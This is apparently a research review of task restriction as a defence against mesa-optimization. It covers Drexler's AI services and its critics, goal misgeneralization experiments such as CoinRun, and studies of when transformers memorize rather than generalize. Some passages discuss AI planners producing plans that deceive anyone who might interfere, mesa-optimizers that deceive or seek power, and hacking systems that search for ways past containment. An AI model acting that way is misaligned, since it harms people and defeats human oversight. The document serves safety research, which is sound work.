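This division has exceptions. An objective that penalises computation also changes what training produces, and as the previous section explained, it could discourage search even when the tasks are varied. Aguirre's cap on the computation available to a running system might do the same if it were tight enough. But a short time horizon or a limited set of permissions does not by itself make a network less likely to learn search. Developers should probably combine several restrictions, since each covers failures that the others miss.

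### Whether one system would outperform many

The main practical objection to services is that a unified system would perform better. Shah based this objection on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained on the whole problem overtook systems built from separately designed parts, and in 2019 the same seemed to be happening in robotics. Shah agreed with Drexler that collections of services would come first, because they need less computation, but expected integrated systems to replace them gradually once there was enough computation and data.

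Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives reasons why specialised services might not compete with a single general agent. One is that some tasks don't divide well. To write the critique, Ngo had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawing on conversations, essays and broad background knowledge, and it isn't obvious how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. People also use largely the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once and share them. Ngo describes a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

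Drexler replies that a unified system only looks simpler. A company that combines chemistry, finance and customer relations in one opaque system still needs all three competences and some way to coordinate them, but the structure is now hidden from people who want to inspect it. Ngo accepts that a general system may well have parts, but objects to requiring that their roles be ones humans can specify or understand, because networks tend to do better when training is free to decide how to divide the work. Ngo adds that if any useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

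A commenter under Shah's post suggested an intermediate arrangement. Several services, such as a text classifier, a keyboard corrector and a translator, could share one language model and send their errors back to it during training, improving it for all of them. Shah worried that the shared model would become harder for people to interpret. Sharing would also undo task restriction, because the model would train on every service's task even though each service had only one. A developer who wanted the benefits of narrow training would have to give up this sharing and much of the efficiency it brings.

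The move from single-task networks to broad pretraining has mostly supported Shah and Ngo's view, though a form of Drexler's division of labour survives. AI agents now often hand parts of a job to other agents, but these are frequently copies of the same general model with different instructions, so they do specialised work without specialised training. A later section covers the empirical question of how much less capable a truly narrow system would be.

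### Assembling an agent from services

Even if Drexler is right that services can compete, someone could still connect them into the kind of agent they were supposed to replace. Wei Dai, a researcher who writes on AI safety, raised this objection in the discussion under Shah's post. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the second one access to the internet. Wei Dai saw no reason why this should be hard, or why a bounded planner should produce only harmless plans. A request for a plan to cure cancer could return one that involves deceiving anyone likely to interfere, or even human extinction. The planner's job would end when it delivered the plan, but the plan could extend arbitrarily far into the future.

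Shah thought this arrangement would still be easier to deal with than a single opaque agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. Dangerous subgoals would also appear in the plan, where people or other services could look for them, and the user could ask for a plan that follows the spirit of the request. Shah admitted to having trouble explaining why this felt so different. Wei Dai had also specified that the builder was in a hurry and had altered the planner to write for machines instead of people, which would remove much of the advantage.

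Another participant, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal for software and would want people to break it into narrower ones. After rereading the report, McCluskey concluded that senior decision-makers would have access to powerful planners and would probably keep them from everyone else. That requires responsible organisations to be well ahead of the rest. McCluskey found this plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

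Drexler concedes that advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build, and expects that someone will build them unless others actively prevent it. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hopes that superhuman security services would be in place by then to contain such agents. Wei Dai doubted that the gap between the first powerful services and the first agents would be long enough to prepare this defence.

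An agent may also arise without anyone intending to build one. A collection of specialised systems that handles arbitrary tasks needs something to choose and coordinate its members, and Ngo expects this overseer to need superhuman planning and broad knowledge, and to run for long periods. Companies would also have reasons to give it more authority. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution of it, the company gains little by keeping the executive. The company might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and takes it more seriously than other threats.

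Narrow training only partly addresses the risks of agents assembled from specialised systems. When people build an agent from a planner and an executor, its goal comes from whoever makes the request, so it need not have the kind of hidden objective that makes mesa-optimizers worrying. But a planner that can take on almost any request is itself a general-purpose search, deliberately trained and offered as a product. Strictly restricting each system to its task would rule out such a planner, making the collection of systems safer but much less comprehensive.

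### Narrow systems that are dangerous anyway

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece in the AI publication Transformer, argues that a system without broad abilities could still do great harm through biological weapons or cyberattacks. An expert who wants to make a new pathogen needs a model with powerful biological capabilities, whether or not it can also write poetry. Because AI has advanced unevenly, the piece predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

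These are mainly dangers from people who misuse AI, which task restriction was not meant to prevent. Transformer itself counts loss of control among the risks that do depend on AGI. Drexler warns that services could empower bad actors and hopes that other services will help to detect and defend against them. Still, these dangers matter for any rule that treats narrowness as a sign of safety. If strict liability applied only to systems that combined autonomy, generality and intelligence, a specialised model for designing pathogens would escape it. Aguirre's tiers of regulation could cover such a model, but only if regulators assigned models to tiers by the harm they could do rather than by their breadth.

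Hacking is a harder case than biology because it can also involve loss of control. A narrow system's mistakes are supposed to stay within its domain, as a maze-solver's do. A hacking system's domain is computers, including those that run it and those meant to contain it. If such a system learned to search for ways past security measures and pursued the wrong objective, it could do serious damage even if it could not plan anything outside its specialty.

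## Objections that search survives narrow training, or that its absence is not safety

Proponents of narrow training assume that a network trained on few tasks won't learn to search, and that a network without search is safer. Critics question both assumptions. A network might learn to search from one complicated task, or handle a broad range of tasks without searching. Even a network that has learned only direct responses can pursue the wrong goal with considerable skill.

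### Why one maze might produce a maze-solver

Just before proposing task restriction, Hubinger and colleagues give a reason it might not work. Training tends to favour simple networks. Developers often penalise complexity, for instance by adding a penalty for large weights, and networks seem to lean towards simple functions even without one. If "simple" means "having a short description", search has an advantage, because a procedure for working out answers can be much shorter than a list of the answers. This is why they remarked, as mentioned earlier, that even a single long maze might produce a general maze-solver.

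These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose the network sees the whole maze and has to output a route, choosing left or right at each junction, so that each stored turn takes one bit. Suppose also that the mechanism for reading out a stored list takes 100 bits and a general maze-solver takes 1,000. For a route with 200 junctions, the list needs 300 bits, far fewer than the solver. The two are equally long at 900 junctions. At 5,000 junctions, the list needs 5,100 bits, while the solver still needs only 1,000.

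The solver stays short because it reads the walls from the input. If the maze weren't in the input, the solver would need a stored copy of it, which would normally take more bits than the route. The turns also have to be irregular, because even a long route that alternated left and right would have a very short description.

On this argument, the number of tasks matters less than the length of the shortest set of responses that solves them. Tic-tac-toe has an eight-line strategy, so training on it creates no pressure toward anything more compact. Training on a single maze with thousands of junctions might create that pressure.

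The argument predicts a maze-solver, which is much narrower than a general-purpose planner. A planner that could also handle money and computers would need a longer description, and training on one maze does not reward the addition. In comments under *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, John Wentworth points out that the tricks that make search efficient, such as saving the answers to subproblems, work on a very wide range of problems. Part of a maze-solver might therefore be reusable elsewhere, though the system would still have to learn which actions are available in a new domain and what they lead to.

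### When memorizing wins

Training favors memorizing when the maze is short, as with the 200 junctions above, or when the pressure for simplicity is weak. A network with a million 16-bit weights can store 16 million bits, so it could easily hold the 5,100-bit list.

Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argues that the pressure towards short descriptions is weak in general. A short program can still take extremely long to run. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is useless for long lists. Human programmers like short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent does not share this bias, and Vendrov thinks it favours functions that are small in a different mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions.

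One commenter defended the compression argument without assuming that training measures length. The commenter argued that more weight settings produce simple behaviours than complicated ones, so training that starts from random weights is more likely to arrive at simple behaviours. Vendrov replied that this depends on the kind of network, and that the effect would be negligible for a single square grid of weights. Neither had measurements for realistic networks.

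In the maze example, whether memorising beats search depends on how heavily training penalises running time. Suppose the list takes 5,000 steps, one per junction, and the solver takes 50,000, one per square visited. If the penalty for a step is a tenth of the penalty for a bit, the total penalty is 5,600 for the list and 6,000 for the solver, so memorising wins even on the long maze. If it is a twentieth, the totals are 5,350 and 3,500, so the solver wins.

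Memorizing is also easier to learn gradually. If the network earns some reward for partial progress, each correct turn it memorizes increases its reward immediately, whereas half of a maze-solving algorithm may earn nothing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, tends to produce memorized sequences of actions when the training environment isn't varied enough. The one-maze objection is therefore most convincing when the task has a very long solution, the network has little room to store it, and there is almost no penalty for computation at run time. Developers who rely on narrow training could avoid that combination, for example by limiting how long the network runs.

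### Whether broad tasks need search at all

Rohin Shah objects that if heuristics are good enough for broad tasks, varied training may not produce search either. Restricting the tasks would then be unnecessary for preventing it.

Shah claimed that heuristics could reach any level of performance, in chess and well beyond it, even if adding a hand-written search would improve the results further. In the extreme case, the network becomes a table listing the best move for every chess position. Hubinger and colleagues exclude this case in a footnote that assumes reasonable limits on computation.

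Shah also expected that if a network did learn something like tree search, a larger one trained the same way would not, presumably because it could store more responses. Hubinger and colleagues expect roughly the reverse, arguing that a larger network can represent more algorithms, so training is more likely to find one that searches, provided that search is useful for the task. This is one of the few points in the dispute that an experiment could settle, if researchers had a reliable test for search.

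The hash game described earlier, in which SHA-256 scrambles a string of letters after each turn, is a weaker counterexample to Shah than it looks. Every game starts from an empty string and has ten turns with two options each, so only 1,024 games are possible. A table of 31 moves gives the first player a complete strategy, whatever the opponent does.

The game's inventor also suggested a variant in which a single player starts from a random string, so memorizing fails. A player who can compute the hash and checks all eight ways of playing the last three turns wins more than 99% of the time, compared with about half the time for a player who can't compute it. Search is necessary here because the starting strings vary, as Hubinger and colleagues would predict. But training on a task that requires search won't necessarily produce a network that searches. SHA-256 takes 64 rounds, each of which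 depends on the one before, so a network limited to Vendrov's 50 serial steps probably couldn't compute even one hash.

Vendrov's essay suggests a way to define the "realistic" tasks to which Shah limited the claim. Search is worthwhile in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, but most tasks people want done have plenty. Vendrov cites AlphaStar as an example of how far heuristics can go. It plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level, probably without comparing many possible actions before each move.

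A participant in the discussion with Shah described watching a child play logic puzzles. The child began each new game with a lot of trial and error, then recognised solutions earlier, sometimes immediately. The trial and error returned when the puzzles became harder or changed character. Shah agreed that this was search, but pointed out that it requires a good model of what each action will do. A puzzle's rules provide such a model, which most real situations lack. If networks resemble the child, a network that is only given familiar puzzles would have little use for search, which supports task restriction.

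Shah nevertheless expects deep learning to produce mesa-optimizers if it reaches general human-level ability. Deep learning needs so many examples that it couldn't master every task separately, since it would have to relearn how the world works each time. Together, Shah's two claims suggest that heuristics suffice where training examples are plentiful, and that the pressure to search comes from tasks with few examples. Restricting a system to a few dozen tasks with plenty of examples would then achieve little, because heuristics would have handled those tasks anyway. Restriction would matter mostly for systems meant to handle too many tasks to train for individually, but it rules out building such systems.

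Networks may also combine heuristics and search rather than use only one. The forum post *Clarifying mesa optimization* predicts that researchers will find a "messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities" in networks, not a clean tree search, and that these abilities will grow gradually as models become more powerful. Shah similarly expects systems with broad abilities but no single identifiable objective. On either view, narrow training could reduce the amount of search, but developers shouldn't expect a clear line between networks that search and networks that don't.

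### Going wrong without search

Even if narrow training prevents search, the resulting network may not be safe, as Matthew Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). "Malign generalization" means that a system stays capable in a new situation but uses its capabilities for something its designers didn't intend. Later papers call this goal misgeneralization.

Barnett imagines an agent that controls a lunar lander by checking which of several situations it is in and carrying out a fixed response. The landing pad always lies between two flags, and in training it also happens to be red. When there is red ground to the left, the agent fires the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. When the red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and when the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. If the landing pad is blue and a crater below is red,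 the agent will steer competently into the crater. It never compares two options, and better information wouldn't help because it already locates the red ground correctly.

Evan Hubinger replied that such examples exist in simple environments, but that an agent probably needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Hubinger was "pretty uncertain about that".

Barnett answered that such an agent could be arbitrarily capable, because its fixed responses could include elaborate subroutines, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines might even search, but the failure would still come from the outer list that decides which subroutine to run. Hubinger considered this ordinary optimization with an objective that depends on the situation.

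The lander shows that a system can pursue the wrong goal without any search, but the harm is one lost spacecraft. The Paris agent could do much more damage, but it contains search, which strict task restriction would aim to prevent. Barnett's examples therefore show that a system without search can still behave badly, but they don't refute the view that the gravest risks need search. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted in their original paper that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

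### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization use CoinRun, a simple video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many as they like.

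Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin in its usual place and then moved it to random reachable places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged obstacles well, so their skills had carried over to the new levels even though the intended goal had not. To find out what the agents were pursuing, the experimenters made the end wall passable. In all 114 runs in which an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

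How often an agent gets the coin is a misleading measure of this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the ordinary agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the ordinary agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Slightly varying the coin's position in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test, and more often still at higher percentages. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of every training level. Their agent handled coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

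Other games needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

These experiments don't show that the agents lacked search. Langosco and colleagues did not look for it, and they say that goal misgeneralization can happen with or without mesa-optimization. But "run right and jump over things" could easily be a heuristic policy. In a related game with keys and chests, a small network with no explicit search learned to go for the nearest key, although the task was to open chests.

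### How much variety the intended goal requires

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how often training has to separate the intended goal from its imitation. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do well by the imitation goal and badly by the intended one. For a mouse that has learned to go to the corner, a maze with cheese away from the corner is usually distinguishing.

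Ordinary training can provably leave the wrong goal in place if levels that distinguish it from the right goal are rare enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops when the agent's average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may accept it.

In experiments on small grid mazes, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished it from the intended goal reached about 10% in two of the three games and about 1% in the third. So the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general rule.

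Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and use those levels more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese falls furthest short when the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets trained on more of those levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of these methods produced the intended goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The most powerful version worked in every game with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000, but it needed the exact best possible score for each level, which developers won't have for most real tasks. If training contains no distinguishing levels, these methods fail unless they can create some.

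Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents do when their training fits more than one goal. They trained agents to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, in a new maze each time. They then trained some of the agents on a second object, and tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects to choose from, a situation none had met in training.

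Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs they had not used to work out the scores. So training towards one fixed object still gave the agents fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never needed to choose between. Agents that trained on two objects in separate stages often kept their preferences from the first stage after the second.

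It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced agents more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Broad training doesn't remove the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents built on a language model in simple grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agents always fetched the key and reached the goal. But useless objects that looked like goals also influenced their behaviour. The paper suggests this was because the model had picked up associations in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. A more narrowly trained network might never have learned that link.

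### Too little variety for the goal, too much for the search

Narrow training limits variety to prevent search, but teaching the right goal often requires more variety. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that if many possible objectives perform equally well in the training environment, a mesa-optimizer could learn any of many wrong objectives and only one right one. A developer who restricts the tasks and still ends up with a mesa-optimizer may therefore have made its objective worse.

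However, more varied training doesn't always help a network learn the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that complex environments contain more proxies for that goal, and that pursuing a proxy can take less computation. Humans, for example, seek food and avoid pain without calculating the effect on their descendants. Limiting running time might discourage search, but it could also make the network more likely to pursue a proxy.

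In CoinRun, the layouts varied enough to make the agents skilful, but the coin's position never varied, so training didn't teach them which goal to use their skills for. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. With much less variety, an agent is more likely to memorize a sequence of actions and get stuck when something changes. They consider this failure less dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes. Very narrow training may therefore be safer than moderately narrow training, even though it teaches the goal less well.

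Developers could try to vary only the features that separate the real goal from its imitations. Moving the coin in 2% of levels is a small change that probably adds little pressure to search. Moving the cheese may add more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested 122 cheese positions for one arrangement of walls. A mouse that always goes to the corner needs to reach only one place, but a mouse that follows the cheese must be able to reach any of the 122. At some point, computing a route becomes easier than storing them all.

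Developers also have to know which features to vary. The methods of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this requirement by looking for situations where the agent does badly, but they need a wide range of situations to choose from and a reward that is correct in all of them. Such methods would be difficult to combine with a policy of keeping training as uniform as possible.

### Keeping a narrow system inside its domain

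Supporters of specialised systems can reply that a system that never leaves its training conditions will never meet the moved coin. Definitions from Abdel Sadek and colleagues can make this reply precise. They write α for the share of distinguishing situations in training and β for the share in use, and their theory of goal misgeneralization concerns cases where β is larger than α. If operators keep β equal to α, an agent with the wrong goal scores as well in use as it did in training. If both shares are 1%, it loses at most 1% of the maximum score on average.

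That is a good answer for a machine in a controlled setting, such as a sorting robot whose owner decides what goes on the conveyor belt. It is weaker where a rare mistake does far more harm than its penalty in training reflected. A lander that met a red crater once in a hundred flights might have an excellent average score and still be unacceptable.

It also requires more than staying within one domain. An operator could use each of these agents only for its intended task and still see it fail because the coin in CoinRun is in a new place or the landing pad is blue. Conditions can also change over time, and people may deliberately look for inputs that make the system fail. The narrower the training, the more of these changes will fall outside it.

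The reply therefore works only if there is some way to enforce the boundary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to research on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do. But such an agent would have to detect the features that matter, and it may not classify a coin placed a few steps to the left as unfamiliar.

There is also still reason to prevent search in a confined system. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in new conditions, but they warn that a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power even in conditions like those of its training. If operators can control a system's surroundings, an imprecise goal may do little harm, and keeping training variety low to discourage search could be a sensible trade. A system that has to work in changing conditions needs enough variety in training to learn what it is supposed to do, even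 if that makes search more likely.

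## Experiments on task variety and memorization

In small experiments, the number of training tasks strongly affects whether a network memorizes those tasks or learns a general way to solve new ones. This supports part of the reasoning behind task restriction, but the number at which networks switch from memorizing to generalizing varies greatly with the kind of task, the size of the network and how it is trained.

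### Regression with a limited set of tasks

Researchers can tell memorizing from generalizing if they pick a problem for which they can calculate both solutions exactly. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of eight input numbers plus random noise. Each set of eight weights is one task.

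The experimenters trained transformers on M tasks, each defined by a set of coefficients drawn at random before training. Each training prompt contained 16 examples from one of these tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. The network had to predict each output from the examples before it, inferring the coefficients because the prompt didn't include them. The experimenters then tested the network on the M training tasks and on new ones.

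The best possible predictor for the M training tasks works from a memorized list of them. It checks how well each task on the list fits the examples in the prompt and predicts with a weighted average of their coefficients. The weight of a task is proportional to

exp(−S / 2σ²)

where S is the total squared error that the task's coefficients would make on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which fits coefficients to the examples alone and pulls them towards zero to allow for noise. With one input per example, its coefficient is the sum of input times output, divided by the sum of the squared inputs plus σ².

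For a made-up example with one input, suppose the training set has two tasks, with coefficients 1 and −1. A prompt from the task with coefficient 1 contains one example, with input 1 and a noisy output of 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 for the coefficient 1 and 3.24 for −1, so their weights are about 0.998 and 0.002. The memorizing predictor uses the list of training tasks, and its weighted average of the coefficients is 0.997. This is much closer to the true coefficient than the ridge regression estimate of 0.8/1.25, or 0.64, which doesn't use the list.

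Suppose the prompt comes from a new task with coefficient 0.5 and gives four examples, each with input 1 and output 0.5. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 2/4.25, or about 0.47. The memorizing predictor has only 1 and −1 on its list, and it puts almost all its weight on 1 because 1 fits the examples better. More examples would shift the remaining weight to 1 as well, even though the correct coefficient is 0.5.

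### Where the switch occurred

The base model in these experiments had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, its errors closely matched those of the memorizing predictor, and the model did very well on training tasks but badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks rose further, its predictions moved gradually towards those of ridge regression.

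Raventós and colleagues located the diversity threshold by training the network on more prompts while keeping the number of tasks the same. The extra prompts made the network's predictions more like the memorizing predictor's when the number of tasks was below the threshold, and more like ridge regression's when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether they doubled the number of prompts per training step or the number of steps.

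The experimenters also tested networks on tasks halfway between two training tasks. A network trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the memorizing predictor. With 1,024 training tasks, it beat the memorizing predictor but fell short of ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. Blurring of memorized tasks does not fully explain this, because the network also did better on new tasks than a memorizing predictor whose stored tasks had been blurred by the best possible amount.

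Even when trained on 1,024 tasks, far below the threshold, the network could partly solve new tasks, so a developer who wants to prevent a general solution can't assume that every number of tasks below the threshold is safe. A cautious limit for this network would be closer to 64 tasks. Limiting the amount of data would not substitute for limiting the number of tasks, because below the threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the network memorize more.

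Above the threshold, the network had a higher error on its training tasks than the memorizing predictor, although training rewarded it only for its performance on those tasks. The experiment is consistent with the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which more tasks favour a general procedure. But the toy model assumes that training finds the solution with the best score, and in this experiment it didn't.

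### What moves the threshold

A smaller network, with four layers and half the width, had a threshold of about 2^11.5 tasks, or 2,900. Making this network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the base model had no effect. So larger networks can memorize more tasks before they switch, at least up to a point. Rohin Shah predicted the same direction for games such as chess.

A task limit found by testing one network can therefore fail for another. Ten thousand tasks is below the base model's threshold but more than three times the small model's. A developer who tested a large network and then trained a small one on the same tasks to save money could get a general solution.

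Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Increasing it over a thousandfold range consistently lowered the number of tasks at which the switch happened, though it also made the network less accurate. Developers use weight decay for reasons unrelated to task restriction, so any limit on tasks would have to come with a limit on weight decay.

Raventós and colleagues also varied the number of inputs, using a larger network. The threshold was roughly 2^14 tasks with 8 inputs, 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32, or about 2,000 tasks per input. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the share that training has to cover shrinks quickly. A training set can therefore cover a tiny share of the possible tasks and still be varied enough to produce a general solution.

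### A race between two solutions

A shortage of capacity could explain the switch, though a rough count makes this less obvious. The coefficients of 16,384 tasks come to about 131,000 numbers, and a transformer with the base model's dimensions has around 1.6 million weights. The count doesn't rule out a shortage, because the network also needs weights to find and use the right coefficients.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, propose that whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on which solution it learns faster. They gave a small transformer a prompt containing 100 items, each with one of two labels, and then asked for the label of one of them. The network could either memorize every label in the training set or learn to find the matching item in the prompt. It switched from memorizing to searching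 the prompt when the training set had about 10,000 items.

In their account, separate parts of the network learn to memorize the items and to look in the prompt at the same time. The time needed to memorize grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. The time needed to learn to look in the prompt doesn't depend on the number of items, except that progress slows as memorizing succeeds. If memorizing finishes first, almost no error is left for gradient descent to reduce, and the network never learns to look in the prompt.

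This theory predicted that the threshold would grow as prompt length to the power 1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. The part of the researchers' network that memorized could eventually have stored every item at the sizes they tested, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the switch. They acknowledge that a lack of capacity could cause it in other networks.

Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold that differed only in their random starting weights. Some learned to use information in the prompt fairly early and others never did, with few in between. One training run is therefore poor evidence that a given number of tasks is safe. A developer would need to repeat the run many times, which is easy with a small transformer but very expensive with a large one.

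Details unrelated to the number of items also mattered. When every prompt contained exactly 50 items with each label, the threshold rose greatly, and many networks never learned to look in the prompt. Normally, the more common label in a prompt is slightly more likely to be the answer, because the matching item adds to that label's count. This weak clue helps the network start learning to look in the prompt.

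How often each item occurs also matters. If a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language, a network may never finish memorizing the rare ones. In that case, the theory predicts that it will eventually learn to look in the prompt. A training set with many rare cases could therefore produce a general solution even if a handful of cases make up most of the data.

### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

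In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain the switch as a tradeoff between how well each solution fits the training data and how complicated it is. The memorizing solution fits better but has to include a list of the tasks, so it gets more complicated with every task added, while the general solution stays the same size.

They express the balance between the two as

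γ × N^(1−α) × (fit advantage of memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing)

where N is the number of training steps and γ and α are constants. When the result is positive, the network should behave more like the memorizing predictor. To estimate complexity, they took the code and data for each predictor and measured how small a file they could compress them into. They used the fitted difference in complexity raised to a power, which lets the penalty vary from one network to another.

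After fitting three numbers, they could predict which solution a network would resemble, with correlations of 0.98 or more in linear regression and two other kinds of problem. This is evidence for the pressure towards short descriptions that Hubinger and colleagues relied on and Ivan Vendrov doubted. But the fitted penalty for complexity fell exponentially as the networks became wider, and wider networks memorized more. If this continued at much larger sizes, Vendrov's doubts would be more justified for deployed networks than for those in these experiments.

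The two explanations largely agree about what happens, but they imply different interventions. If a network settles on the simpler solution, developers should change the network's size or the penalties on its weights. If it settles on the solution it learns faster, anything that helps it learn the general solution sooner also lowers the threshold, even if neither solution's complexity changes.

### Two thresholds in one network

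Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that speed and capacity each matter, but at different numbers of tasks. Each task was a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A chain with ten states is defined by a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. The network was given a sequence of states from one chain and had to predict the next state.

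A general solution is to look back for earlier occurrences of the current state and count which states followed them. The memorizing solution is to work out which training chain produced the sequence and use the stored table for that chain. Gibson and colleagues traced which connections affected the output and found that the network used different mechanisms for the two solutions. The memorizing mechanism built up a summary of the whole sequence that identified the chain. When they took this summary from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network switched to predicting from the first chain's table.

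With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized and never learned the general solution. This threshold depended on how quickly the network learned each solution. Slowing only the learning of the general solution roughly doubled the threshold, although the network's design and the training data stayed the same. Giving the memorizing part of the network the identity of the current chain raised the threshold about tenfold. The slowing experiment is hard to explain by fit and simplicity alone, since it changed neither the fit nor the complexity of either solution.

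With more than 94 chains, the network learned the general solution first but could still memorize later. Gibson and colleagues estimate that memorizing becomes impossible at around 7,000 chains, where the network runs out of capacity. The step that turns the summary back into the right probabilities was mostly what limited this capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing mechanism, removing one layer from the part that performs this step cut the limit by a factor of ten.

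To keep a general solution from forming even temporarily, training would have to use fewer than 94 chains. It could use many more if only the finished network matters and training lasts long enough for memorization to take over.

### How many tasks, and which ones

Mathematical analysis of a simpler network gives a much lower threshold. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied regression with a single layer of attention, the operation by which a transformer compares items in its input, stripped down until they could solve it. In the limit of very long prompts and very large training sets, the network's error on new tasks exceeds its error on training tasks by

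(1 − κ) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) when κ is below 1, and by 0 when κ is above 1

where κ is the number of tasks divided by the number of inputs, ρ is the noise and c depends on the sizes of the training set and the prompts. With 100 inputs and no noise, the gap is 0.75 for 25 tasks, 0.5 for 50 and zero for 100. Fewer than 100 tasks leave some directions in the space of possible coefficients unexplored, and the network learns nothing about those.

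For eight inputs, this formula gives a threshold of about eight tasks, whereas the base model of Raventós and colleagues needed over 16,000. The two thresholds measure slightly different things, but most of the gap probably comes from differences between the networks. The simplified network applies the same linear operation to every prompt, so it can't store and retrieve separate tasks as a full transformer can. In both cases the threshold grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

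| Study | Tasks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, base model | Regression with 8 inputs | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, small model | Regression with 8 inputs | About 2,900 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labelled items | About 10,000 |
| Lu and colleagues | Regression with d inputs | d |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains with 10 states | About 94 for a general solution to form, about 7,000 for it to last |

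These experiments all used tiny networks on artificial problems, and the thresholds still range from a handful of tasks to tens of thousands. Nobody could use them to decide how many tasks to train a robot or a medical system on. A developer would have to find the threshold for each new system by experiment, which means training versions that cross it.

The choice of training tasks may matter as much as their number. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of tasks of one kind from the number of different kinds. Kwon, Xu and colleagues proved that training the simplified attention network on several kinds lets it solve any new task that combines directions found in the training tasks, even if no training task combined them. It fails on tasks that need other directions. For example, if some training tasks use only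 the first and second inputs and others only the second and third, the network could handle a task that combines the first and third inputs, but not one that depends on a fourth.

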